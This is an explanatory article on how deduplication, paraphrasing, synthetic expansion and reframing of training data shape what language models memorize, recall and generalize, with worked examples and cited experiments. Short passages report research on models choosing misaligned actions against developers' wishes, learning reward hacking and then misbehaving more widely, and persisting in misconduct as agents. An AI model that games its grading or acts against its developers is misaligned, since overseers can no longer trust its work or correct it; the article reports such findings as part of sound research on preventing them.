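# Rewriting training data to control what language models memorize and what they generalize

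## Memorized text, recalled facts and learned dispositions

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, the training corpus, by adjusting the program's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it gives a higher probability to whatever came next in each passage. What the model can later repeat, report or do depends heavily on the corpus, so developers have begun to edit it. They remove duplicate pages, and they use another model to rephrase pages, write hundreds of new documents around the same facts, or retell a story so that it carries a different lesson about how to behave.

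How much control this gives is a harder question than it looks, because a model can keep quite different things from one passage, and an edit that removes one of them may leave another untouched. An invented passage makes the differences easier to see:

> Ilse Varga ran the tide station at Port Hallam for nineteen years. In March 2009 she found that a faulty gauge had made four years of her published tables wrong. Nobody else had noticed. She wrote to the harbor board the same afternoon, and the board did not renew her contract.

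### What a model can keep

The simplest thing a model can retain from its training data is the exact wording. A model shows *verbatim memorization* when it is given the start of a passage from that data and continues it word for word. To test for this, researchers split a passage in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and compare its output with the rest. Given the Varga passage up to "a faulty", a model that has memorized it continues with "gauge had made four years of her published tables wrong" and carries on to the end. Most researchers use a prefix and a continuation of 50 tokens each, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024). A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The Varga passage has about sixty tokens, too few for the usual test. The test needs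 a minimum length because a model can guess a short continuation without having seen it.

A copy fails this test if even one spelling differs, so some researchers also count close matches. A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because models often pick each token partly at random and another attempt may succeed. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which random picking nearly doubled the risk of leaking training text, compared with always taking the most likely token.

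In *factual recall*, by contrast, the model gives a fact from its training data in answer to a question worded differently from the source. For example, "Which employer dropped a tide-keeper who had reported her own mistake?" shares hardly a word with the passage. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between reproducing a text and retaining the associations in it. Recall is hard to test because a model may guess the right answer. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by inventing events and using only questions that a strong model could not answer without the invented documents. But after training, multiple-choice scores also rose on events that the researchers had held back, though by somewhat less, so some of the gain must have come from familiarity with how such stories tend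 to go.

A *disposition* is the hardest of the three to identify. It is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. Varga reports her own error although silence would have been safer. One page about her is unlikely to change how a model behaves, but thousands of texts in which people or machines admit mistakes might. A test for that change has to use a situation unrelated to tides and harbors. For example, a model that keeps a client's accounts could find that a total it delivered last week is wrong and that the client has not noticed. The test would check whether the model tells the client.

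Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a test of this kind with 4,174 scenarios, each offering an AI system one acceptable action and one misaligned action that served the system's own ends against its developers' wishes. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they generated documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and acted well, leaving the other 1,503 without any. Making these documents about 1% of the training text reduced how often a model of 6.9 billion parameters chose the misaligned action, from 45% to 9% on the scenarios with matching documents and from 40% to 6% on the rest. The second drop is evidence for a disposition, though imperfect, because the unmatched scenarios also came from writing on AI safety and had the same two-option format. A model's conduct in a longer task can also differ from its choice between two written options. *Alignment midtraining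 for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat-like exchanges, but its misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

### Storing a fact and reaching it

A language model has to store facts that it cannot work out from patterns in language, such as that the Port Hallam board dropped Ilse Varga. To answer a new question about such a fact, it must also get from the words of the question to the stored fact. For facts, at least, memorization therefore cannot be the opposite of generalization. Learning theory has long treated the two as opposites, on the grounds that a model that memorizes has fitted the noise in its examples and missed the pattern. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) takes the contrary position, that memorization is the foundation from which generalization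 emerges.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the two requirements, storage and access, separately for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the fact. To test access, they asked it four questions without that text, in two wordings and two directions. "Which tide station did Ilse Varga run?" follows the direction of the source, while "Who ran the tide station at Port Hallam?" reverses it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed on 26–34% when they had to answer immediately and on 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first.

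Rewording alone made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing the source's order did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed that order and 74% when the question reversed it, although reversed questions were no harder for the models in multiple-choice form. Obscurity had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

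Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that the phrasing of a question could shift a model's reliance on memorized knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. Their prompts also contained a statement that contradicted the memorized fact, so the phrasing affected which of the two sources the model used. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that plain rewording does little harm.

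Using a fact is harder than reporting it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on biomedical and academic facts that almost none of them had known. The models then answered 97–99.8% of direct questions correctly, but only 5–18% of questions that chained two of the new facts together. (For Varga, a chained question would ask which county she worked in, after the model had learned from another page which county Port Hallam is in.) The researchers next copied the model's internal representation of the entity in question from one layer to another, without adding any new information, and accuracy on the chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The facts were present but did not reach the layers that could use them. Those gains are an upper bound, since the researchers chose the layers after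 seeing which ones worked best.

Training a model to memorize more does not close such gaps by itself. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize. In GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, increasing the pressure raised accuracy on questions the model had trained on, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed flat.

### Four ways to change the passage

Suppose two hundred websites have copied the Varga passage. *Deduplication* removes all but one copy. It can also catch near-duplicates, which differ by small edits such as a new headline. The facts stay in the corpus as long as one version does. Deduplication also misses a lot of repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively cleaned corpora retain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat one another's content.

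*Paraphrasing* restates the text in other words while keeping its content:

> After nineteen years at Port Hallam's tide station, Ilse Varga lost her post in 2009. She had told the harbor board that a broken gauge had spoiled four years of her tables, an error no one else had caught.

The restatement uses new wording but introduces an error. It dates the end of the job to 2009, while the original gives that year for the discovery. A student model trained on a corpus that another model has rewritten receives such errors as if they were in the source.

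Paraphrasing training text can make a model more likely to act on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then addressed the model as Pangolin, in English, and checked whether it replied in German. With 300 identical copies of each description, the model acted correctly in at most 6% of cases across seven such chatbots, which the researchers considered indistinguishable from the untrained model's 2%. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. Even small models could recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked about them, but the same training rarely led them to act on the descriptions.

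*Expansion* goes further and produces many synthetic documents, which are model-written texts in the style of ordinary ones. Varga's story becomes a local news report, the minutes of the harbor board, an encyclopedia entry on Port Hallam and a retired pilot's blog post. The rewriting model has to invent details that each document needs but the original lacks, such as the name of the board's chair. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expanded each of their invented events first into a structured fact sheet and then into documents of five styles. Models trained on the fact sheets memorized them almost at once but improved least on the questions. However, there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the dry format from that of heavy repetition.

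*Reframing* keeps the events and changes the stance towards them, or the explanation:

> Pilots steered by Ilse Varga's tables, so she wrote to the harbor board that afternoon instead of replacing the gauge and keeping quiet. She lost her job because of it.

A harsher writer could use the same letter and the same lost contract to portray a woman who foolishly threw away her career over an error nobody would have found. A quiz on names and dates would not distinguish a model trained on one version from a model trained on the other, but a test of disposition might. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned above, a model that had learned reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting its grading without doing the work) went on to misbehave more widely. Documents that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behavior eliminated the wider misconduct.

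### When each change happens

Language models are trained in stages, and the open model family Olmo 3 shows them clearly because its developers published the data for each. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with *pretraining*, which is next-token prediction, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. They followed it with *midtraining* on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Midtraining has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with more specialized data mixed into general text. The next stage is post-training, which includes *fine-tuning*, where the model learns from examples of the responses its developers want, and *reinforcement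 learning*, where it writes its own responses and is rewarded for good ones.

Deduplication is done while preparing data for pretraining. The Olmo team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and exact copies alone made up two thirds of the original pool. The team then deliberately reintroduced some repetition, with up to seven copies of the highest-rated pages.

The reasoning behind that depends on epochs, which are full passes through a body of text. A run of four epochs over a billion tokens trains on four billion. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) valued repeated tokens by how well the model afterwards predicted unseen text. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On average, repeats fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five epochs in shorter runs and after about ten in the longest.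 But repetition is also the best-documented cause of verbatim memorization, which Chai and Xiong did not measure. Even when a second pass improves general ability almost as much as fresh text would, it may bring the model closer to reciting Varga's page.

Paraphrases and expansions entered Olmo 3 mainly at midtraining. The team had a model rewrite mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens, and turned Reddit threads and Wikipedia passages into questions and answers. Sources that the team labels synthetic make up more than half of the midtraining mix. Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI in both pretraining and midtraining, and found that midtraining alone gave most of the benefit. Researchers also use paraphrased and synthetic documents to train finished models further, as Berglund and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for such documents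 because the model writes the text itself. But text the model memorized earlier can survive reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues describe a study of code models in which most text memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized afterward.

### Expression, facts and conduct

Copyright protects the particular wording and arrangement of a work, not the facts in it. Anyone may report that a gauge failed at Port Hallam, but reprinting the four sentences about it may infringe copyright. According to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office considers that the legal status of a model's weights depends on whether the model "has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression". Courts disagree about when that happens. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, over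 song lyrics in OpenAI's models. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to pay compensation. Within days of that ruling, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the High Court in London held that a model's weights do not contain copies of the works it learned from.

Rewording a private fact still reveals it. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number. A model that writes a new sentence about calling Smith on that number reveals the number without copying any passage. Similarly, a paraphrase that resolves a copyright concern may not protect Ilse Varga's privacy if she does not want people to know how her job ended.

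Both kinds of retention distort benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. If the answers leak into the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Ettinger and colleagues cite reinforcement learning studies in which meaningless rewards improved a model as much as correct ones did, which they attribute to midtraining data that contained the test. A filter that looks only for a question's exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

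Conduct is the least predictable of these concerns, because the behavior a model generalizes to may not resemble its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to take the risky option and could then report this tendency, with answers such as "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes work in which researchers trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it began to act in general as if it belonged to that century. Other researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code or risky financial advice, and the models then misbehaved in many unrelated areas.

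## What theory predicts about repetition and paraphrase

A model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorized it or may have guessed well. For example, "The murder was committed by John Doe" is easy to guess because John Doe is a stock name. The usual test, which gives the model a prefix and checks whether it produces the continuation, cannot distinguish memorization from guessing, so studying how rewriting affects memorization requires a better measure.

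### Memory or a good guess

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had trained on a text with models that had not. They call the difference *counterfactual memorization*. For a text x,

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random part of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M measures how well that model predicts the text x. E is the average over many such parts and training runs. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens predicted correctly as M. If models predict 90% of a text's tokens correctly after training on it and 30% otherwise, the text scores 0.6. A text that models predict equally well either way scores zero, even if they can recite it easily.

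The researchers trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, with every model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, and reused those 400 models for all the texts. Training a separate pair of models for every text would have taken too much compute, and the difference between two single runs would have been mostly noise. Template pages about stock options scored about 0.04, a news report about a suspended student 0.28, and an old news item in capital letters 0.65.

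Repetition lowers this score, although it makes verbatim recall more likely. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. The score subtracts the results of models that trained without a page, but those models have often trained on another copy of it. If a page has ten near-copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the corpus, 94% of the models that trained without the page will have trained on at least one near-copy. So if two hundred websites carry the Varga passage, each copy would score close to zero, because one copy makes little difference, even if the model could recite every word.

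The same subtraction can measure how much training on one text improves prediction of another. This *counterfactual influence* was 0.38 between two copies of the same article, 0.07 between two slightly different reports of a hockey game, and 0.04 between two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other. Zhang and colleagues had no collection of true paraphrases to measure, but they suggested that widely separated versions of the same Wikipedia article could supply one.

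Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large modern model for this purpose. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use a single finished model. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" has a low ratio because it is fairly likely after many openings, while "Gauge had made four years of her published tables wrong" has a high one because it is very unlikely after anything but the Varga passage. They count a text as memorized if the model has a real chance of producing the continuation and the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set for each model using phrases that are easy to predict.

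By this measure, 55–90% of the sequences that count as memorized under a plain verbatim test in the largest Llama and OPT models are consistent with common phrasing. The highest figure is for four-token continuations, many of them famous names. But in a set of 50-token continuations that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% were also consistent with common phrasing. The evidence that the ratio can stand in for counterfactual memorization comes from small experiments, one of which found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures across 50 passages. The two should give different results for the two hundred copies of the Varga passage, because the text remains unlikely after a random prefix, which would make its ratio high.

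### Why a model has to memorize rare facts

Zhang and colleagues adapted their formula from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit even the odd and mislabeled examples in their training data. Feldman's answer relies on the long tail found in many datasets, where a few kinds of example are common and many are rare.

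A program learning to name birds from n labeled photographs will see some kinds of photograph, such as a certain species from below, only once. If that kind makes up about one in n of all photographs, it will probably come up again, and remembering the label will help. If it is a thousand times rarer, remembering the label is almost useless. The program can't tell from one example which kind it has seen, so it has to memorize the useless labels along with the useful ones or lose accuracy.

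Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for each single-occurrence example it fails to fit. Here τ is the expected frequency, in future data, of an item that has appeared once so far. Feldman calculated τ for 50,000 examples from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 items, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In that case, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples occur once. With ten equally common labels, failing to fit those examples adds about 7 percentage points to the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

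The proof assumes that the learner is not given the frequency of each kind of example and cannot infer the label of a single example from the rest of the data. In realistic data, where hardly any photograph occurs twice, memorizing one example must also help with others of the same kind, a condition that Feldman calls coupling. The tail must also contain enough items with a frequency near one in n. If every item is either common or far rarer than that, ignoring the single examples barely increases the learner's error.

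Varga's dismissal fits these assumptions well, since nothing else in a corpus would imply it. But Feldman's theorem is about labels, and a label is more like a fact than a passage. A model could satisfy the theorem by memorizing that the board dropped Varga, without memorizing any of the sentences that report it. A later extension shows that in some settings, near-best accuracy requires memorizing much more of an example than its label. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If Feldman's argument carries over to language models, rewriting a rare text can let a model avoid memorizing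 its wording, but the model must still memorize the fact in some form to answer questions about it.

### How much a model can hold

In information theory, storing a choice among V equally likely options takes log₂ V bits, so a coin toss takes one bit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only from memory. As the number of strings grew, the total amount a model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and counted only the facts in them. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

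These set-ups let us compare the information in a passage with that in a fact. Morris and colleagues drew each token from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token contained 11 bits and a 100-token passage would contain 1,100. Allen-Zhu and Li drew dates of birth from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so each date was one of 67,200 possibilities and contained about 16 bits. The passage would contain almost seventy times as much information as the date. Storing the passage would take about 306 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, and storing the date would take about eight at 2 bits per parameter.

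Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens, so 1,100 bits is an extreme case. If a model that has never seen a passage gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, each token takes only 3 bits to encode and the whole passage takes 300, which is still nearly twenty times as many as the date.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It cannot have memorized more than a tiny fraction of its corpus, and capacity alone does not determine which parts it memorized.

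The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task and on how researchers count. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as a range of 2 to 4. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts until they made no errors. The width the models needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but each new entity also needed its own entry in the vocabulary table, which made up 99% of all parameters at the largest size. With that table included, the models stored 2.04–2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Models could be smaller when some facts followed from others, such as sibling relations stated in both directions,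 but only with careful tuning of the training settings.

Paraphrases take up little extra model capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li compared biographies that had a new wording at almost every exposure with biographies that the model saw 1,000 times in one fixed wording. Models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter in both cases. They stored slightly less with the fixed wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to models wasting capacity on sentence structure. Models also stored close to 2 bits per parameter when they saw 40 versions of each biography, written by Llama 2, 25 times each. Irrelevant details that Llama 2 had added caused a small loss. But when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Adding a special token at the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

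### Privacy when many texts share a secret

Capacity limits a model's total memory but gives no assurance about any particular secret. *Differential privacy* does, by limiting how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. It relies on the same comparison as counterfactual memorization, with the worst case in place of the average. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible resulting models,

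Pr[ A(D) in R ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(D′) in R ]

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one page about Ilse Varga to the corpus could make training at most 10.5% more likely to produce a model that reveals her dismissal. No text could have a counterfactual memorization score above about 0.1.

Suppose that k pages report the dismissal. Removing them one at a time can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε at each step, and so by up to e^(kε) in total. The guarantee of ε for one page therefore weakens to kε for all k pages, a rule known as *group privacy*. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4 for twenty pages and almost half a billion for two hundred, which is effectively no protection. The calculation doesn't depend on the pages' wording, so twenty paraphrases weaken the guarantee exactly as much as twenty copies, but deduplication would remove only the copies.

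The bound describes the worst case, and actual leakage may be much smaller. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points to tighter bounds for DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, which limits each record's effect on the parameters and adds random noise. Developers can also treat all of a user's text as one record, but other people write about that user too. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, so deleting all of Alice's messages still leaves the divorce in Bob's. They also consider the 300 journalists who discussed the leaked Panama Papers for a year before publication. Deduplicating their emails might not stop a model from learning about the investigation, because the emails shared a subject but were not copies.

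Paraphrasing without a privacy mechanism gives no privacy guarantee. If the corpus contains the Varga passage, the rewriting model can restate her dismissal in the text used to train the student, and nothing limits how much the student's answers then differ from those of a student whose corpus never mentioned her. A guarantee would require a mechanism such as calibrated noise, either in the rewriting or in the student's training.

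Such mechanisms reduce accuracy, and Feldman's argument helps explain why. A model that is not allowed to depend on any single record cannot memorize rare cases. In results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Feldman also cites work that found private models made their errors on outliers and atypical examples.

### Predictions for experiments

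The first of three predictions is that less exact repetition should mean less verbatim recall. Morris and colleagues found the likely lower limit by training models on web text with every duplicate removed. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that models could complete word for word fell until it matched the share for passages they had never seen, so the remaining completions were good guesses. Ordinary deduplication may not reduce recall that far, because a model can also piece a passage together from others that partly overlap with it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), calls this "mosaic memory".

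Paraphrasing the training data should preserve or strengthen a model's memory of the facts in it. Every paraphrase of a biography, for example, repeats the 16 bits of the birth date while changing the words around them. Allen-Zhu and Li's results make this prediction plausible but do not settle how much a model learns from each paraphrased token in ordinary training. Later work on web text has fitted a scaling law for that quantity. The same prediction applies to any error that the rewriting model repeats in every paraphrase.

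Theory predicts that rewording alone will not protect private facts. If varied wording strengthens a model's recall of facts, it could even make private ones easier to extract. Researchers can test this by planting biographies in pretraining data.

Theory makes no comparable prediction about dispositions. A rule such as "report your own errors" takes very few bits, so capacity does not prevent a model from learning it, but developers cannot infer from capacity how many documents they would need. Researchers could adapt counterfactual influence by scoring a model's conduct in a test scenario instead of its predictions. They would have to leave out the whole set of documents, because the effect of one among thousands would be too small to detect. A deeper difficulty is that Feldman's coupling condition assumes that learning from one example carries over to others of the same kind, and it takes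 the kinds as given. A developer who writes stories about people like Varga assumes that a scientist with faulty tables and an AI model with a wrong total in a client's accounts are examples of the same kind, but no theorem yet supports this assumption.

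## Controlled experiments with invented facts

To test whether paraphrasing helps a model learn a fact, researchers need to know how often the fact appeared in the model's training data and in what words. They rarely know this about real facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that even with full access to a modern corpus, it is hard to estimate how often a particular fact occurs. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or trained on a quiz page that gave the answer.

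Invented facts avoid both problems. One example from the same paper is that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. No model can have learned this before the experiment, and the researchers can count every training sentence that mentions it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) uses a matrix to specify which facts appear in which sentence templates.

### One biography or five

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li built a collection of biographies of 100,000 invented people, which many later studies have adapted. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A program put these details into six sentences, choosing each sentence from about fifty templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

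Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch only on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning showed the model what an answer looks like, but it had to answer questions about the test half using what it had learned from their biographies.

With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Even that figure is flattering, because always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the questions about the employer's city right. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Different versions of the biographies gave very different results:

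| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the test half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, so a paraphrase that keeps the original sentence order would miss most of the gain. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to ask the rewriting model to shuffle sentences too. They argue that a small model is enough, because rewriting doesn't require knowledge of the facts.

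### Where in the text a fact becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li used *probes* to find out why the single biography failed. As a model processes a text, it computes an internal state at each token, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from that state. Allen-Zhu and Li placed probes at six points in each biography, one just before each fact.

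In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, accuracy was already close to 100% before the model had read any of the six facts.

The first model had apparently learned that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT works for Meta. This lets it complete the biography but not answer a question that gives only a name. Shuffling the facts prevents the model from relying on earlier ones, because only the name then reliably comes before every fact. The Varga passage has the same weakness. Her dismissal comes last, after the dates, the gauge and the letter, so a model trained on two hundred identical copies might recite the passage and still be unable to recall her dismissal when given only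 her name.

The researchers also gave the model only a person's name and probed its internal state for the six facts. Probe accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the model's answers after fine-tuning. If pretraining had not tied a fact to the name, fine-tuning could not make up for it, so in this setting developers would have to rewrite the text before pretraining.

Two methods avoided this problem. The first was to mix questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the question-answer pairs, then connected them to the biographies of the same people, and only later could answer questions about anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The question-answer pairs made up four fifths of the training entries.

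The other way was to add better-documented people to the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not help, so the extra text apparently had to resemble the biographies. If the effect carries over to real corpora, a model might learn to recall Varga's dismissal from a single page because it was also trained on many varied accounts of better-known people.

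### Stages of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, partly explain the celebrity effect. They trained models on similar biographies and tested them throughout training, using wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The model first quickly learned which answers are common, such as the usual birth cities. It then stopped improving for a while, doing no better than a model that knew these overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

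During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the fact is needed. (Attention is the part of the network that lets the state at one token draw on earlier tokens.) To check this, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

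The same patterns work for everyone, so a model can develop them on a few people who appear often. Making some people more frequent than others shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance led to overfitting and slowed learning about the rarest people. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone worked better than a fixed mixture. These results support some repetition early in training, provided that the wording varies, since Zucchet and colleagues repeated people but never a whole biography.

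In the third stage, as soon as the models learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never encountered. Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, a model lost much of its knowledge of the original people and had learned little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss.

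### Invented events in ordinary styles

Template sentences don't look much like web pages. For FictionalQA, the dataset of invented events described earlier, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts about each event. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

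Verbatim memorization and broader learning peaked at different times. Early in training, the models got better at predicting unseen documents about the same events as their training documents. With more passes, they learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of the training documents but got worse at predicting the unseen ones. When invented documents made up half or all of the training text, the models memorized them verbatim without first improving on the unseen documents. Stopping early or mixing the documents with more other text therefore affected what the models retained, even though the documents' wording stayed the same.

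Heavy repetition is only one possible reason the terse fact sheets helped least with questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models learn facts partly from the statistical features of running text, which a list lacks. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that a model may also learn a sheet as a sequence, without linking each fact to the event, because the sheet gives its facts once and in a fixed order.

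The question scores are weak evidence of factual recall. They also rose on held-back events, reaching 43.4% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 45.3% on events in its training data. In addition, the automatic procedure that assembled the multiple-choice options put the phrase "Western and Eastern" into nearly a third of the questions, whether or not it made sense there. The model had originally chosen this phrase in about a quarter of the questions that it learned to answer. It could have improved on those questions by learning to reject an absurd option, without learning the fact.

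### Facts that work in only one direction

Even a model trained on varied paraphrases of a fact can fail to recall it in the reverse order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, the correct name was no more probable after the description than a random name.

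The model could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so it did not lack the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model associates with A, because it has to predict B from A. This training does not require it to predict A from B.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a fair test of reversal needs the proper inverse of the relation. For example, "Ilse Varga ran the tide station" implies that the station was run by Varga, but "Varga was a tide-keeper" does not imply that any given tide-keeper is Varga.

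The effect is weaker in released models, probably because well-known facts appear online in both directions. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-5, though they used different facts and counted only those the model had stored.

Shuffling sentences does not teach models to name a person from biographical details. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in a companion study, accuracy was close to zero even with five shuffled biographies per person that gave the full name in every sentence, because the name still came before the details. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name.

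A developer can reverse text without a rewriting model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reversed the word order of the biographies, kept names and other entities intact, and trained on both versions. Accuracy in naming a person from all six details rose from 0% to 99%. Accuracy from the birth date alone stayed at 0%, because the name now came after all the details and the model had associated it with their combination. The method helped much less with real facts. When the researchers pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy in naming a celebrity from a parent rose from 0.9% to only 3.6%.

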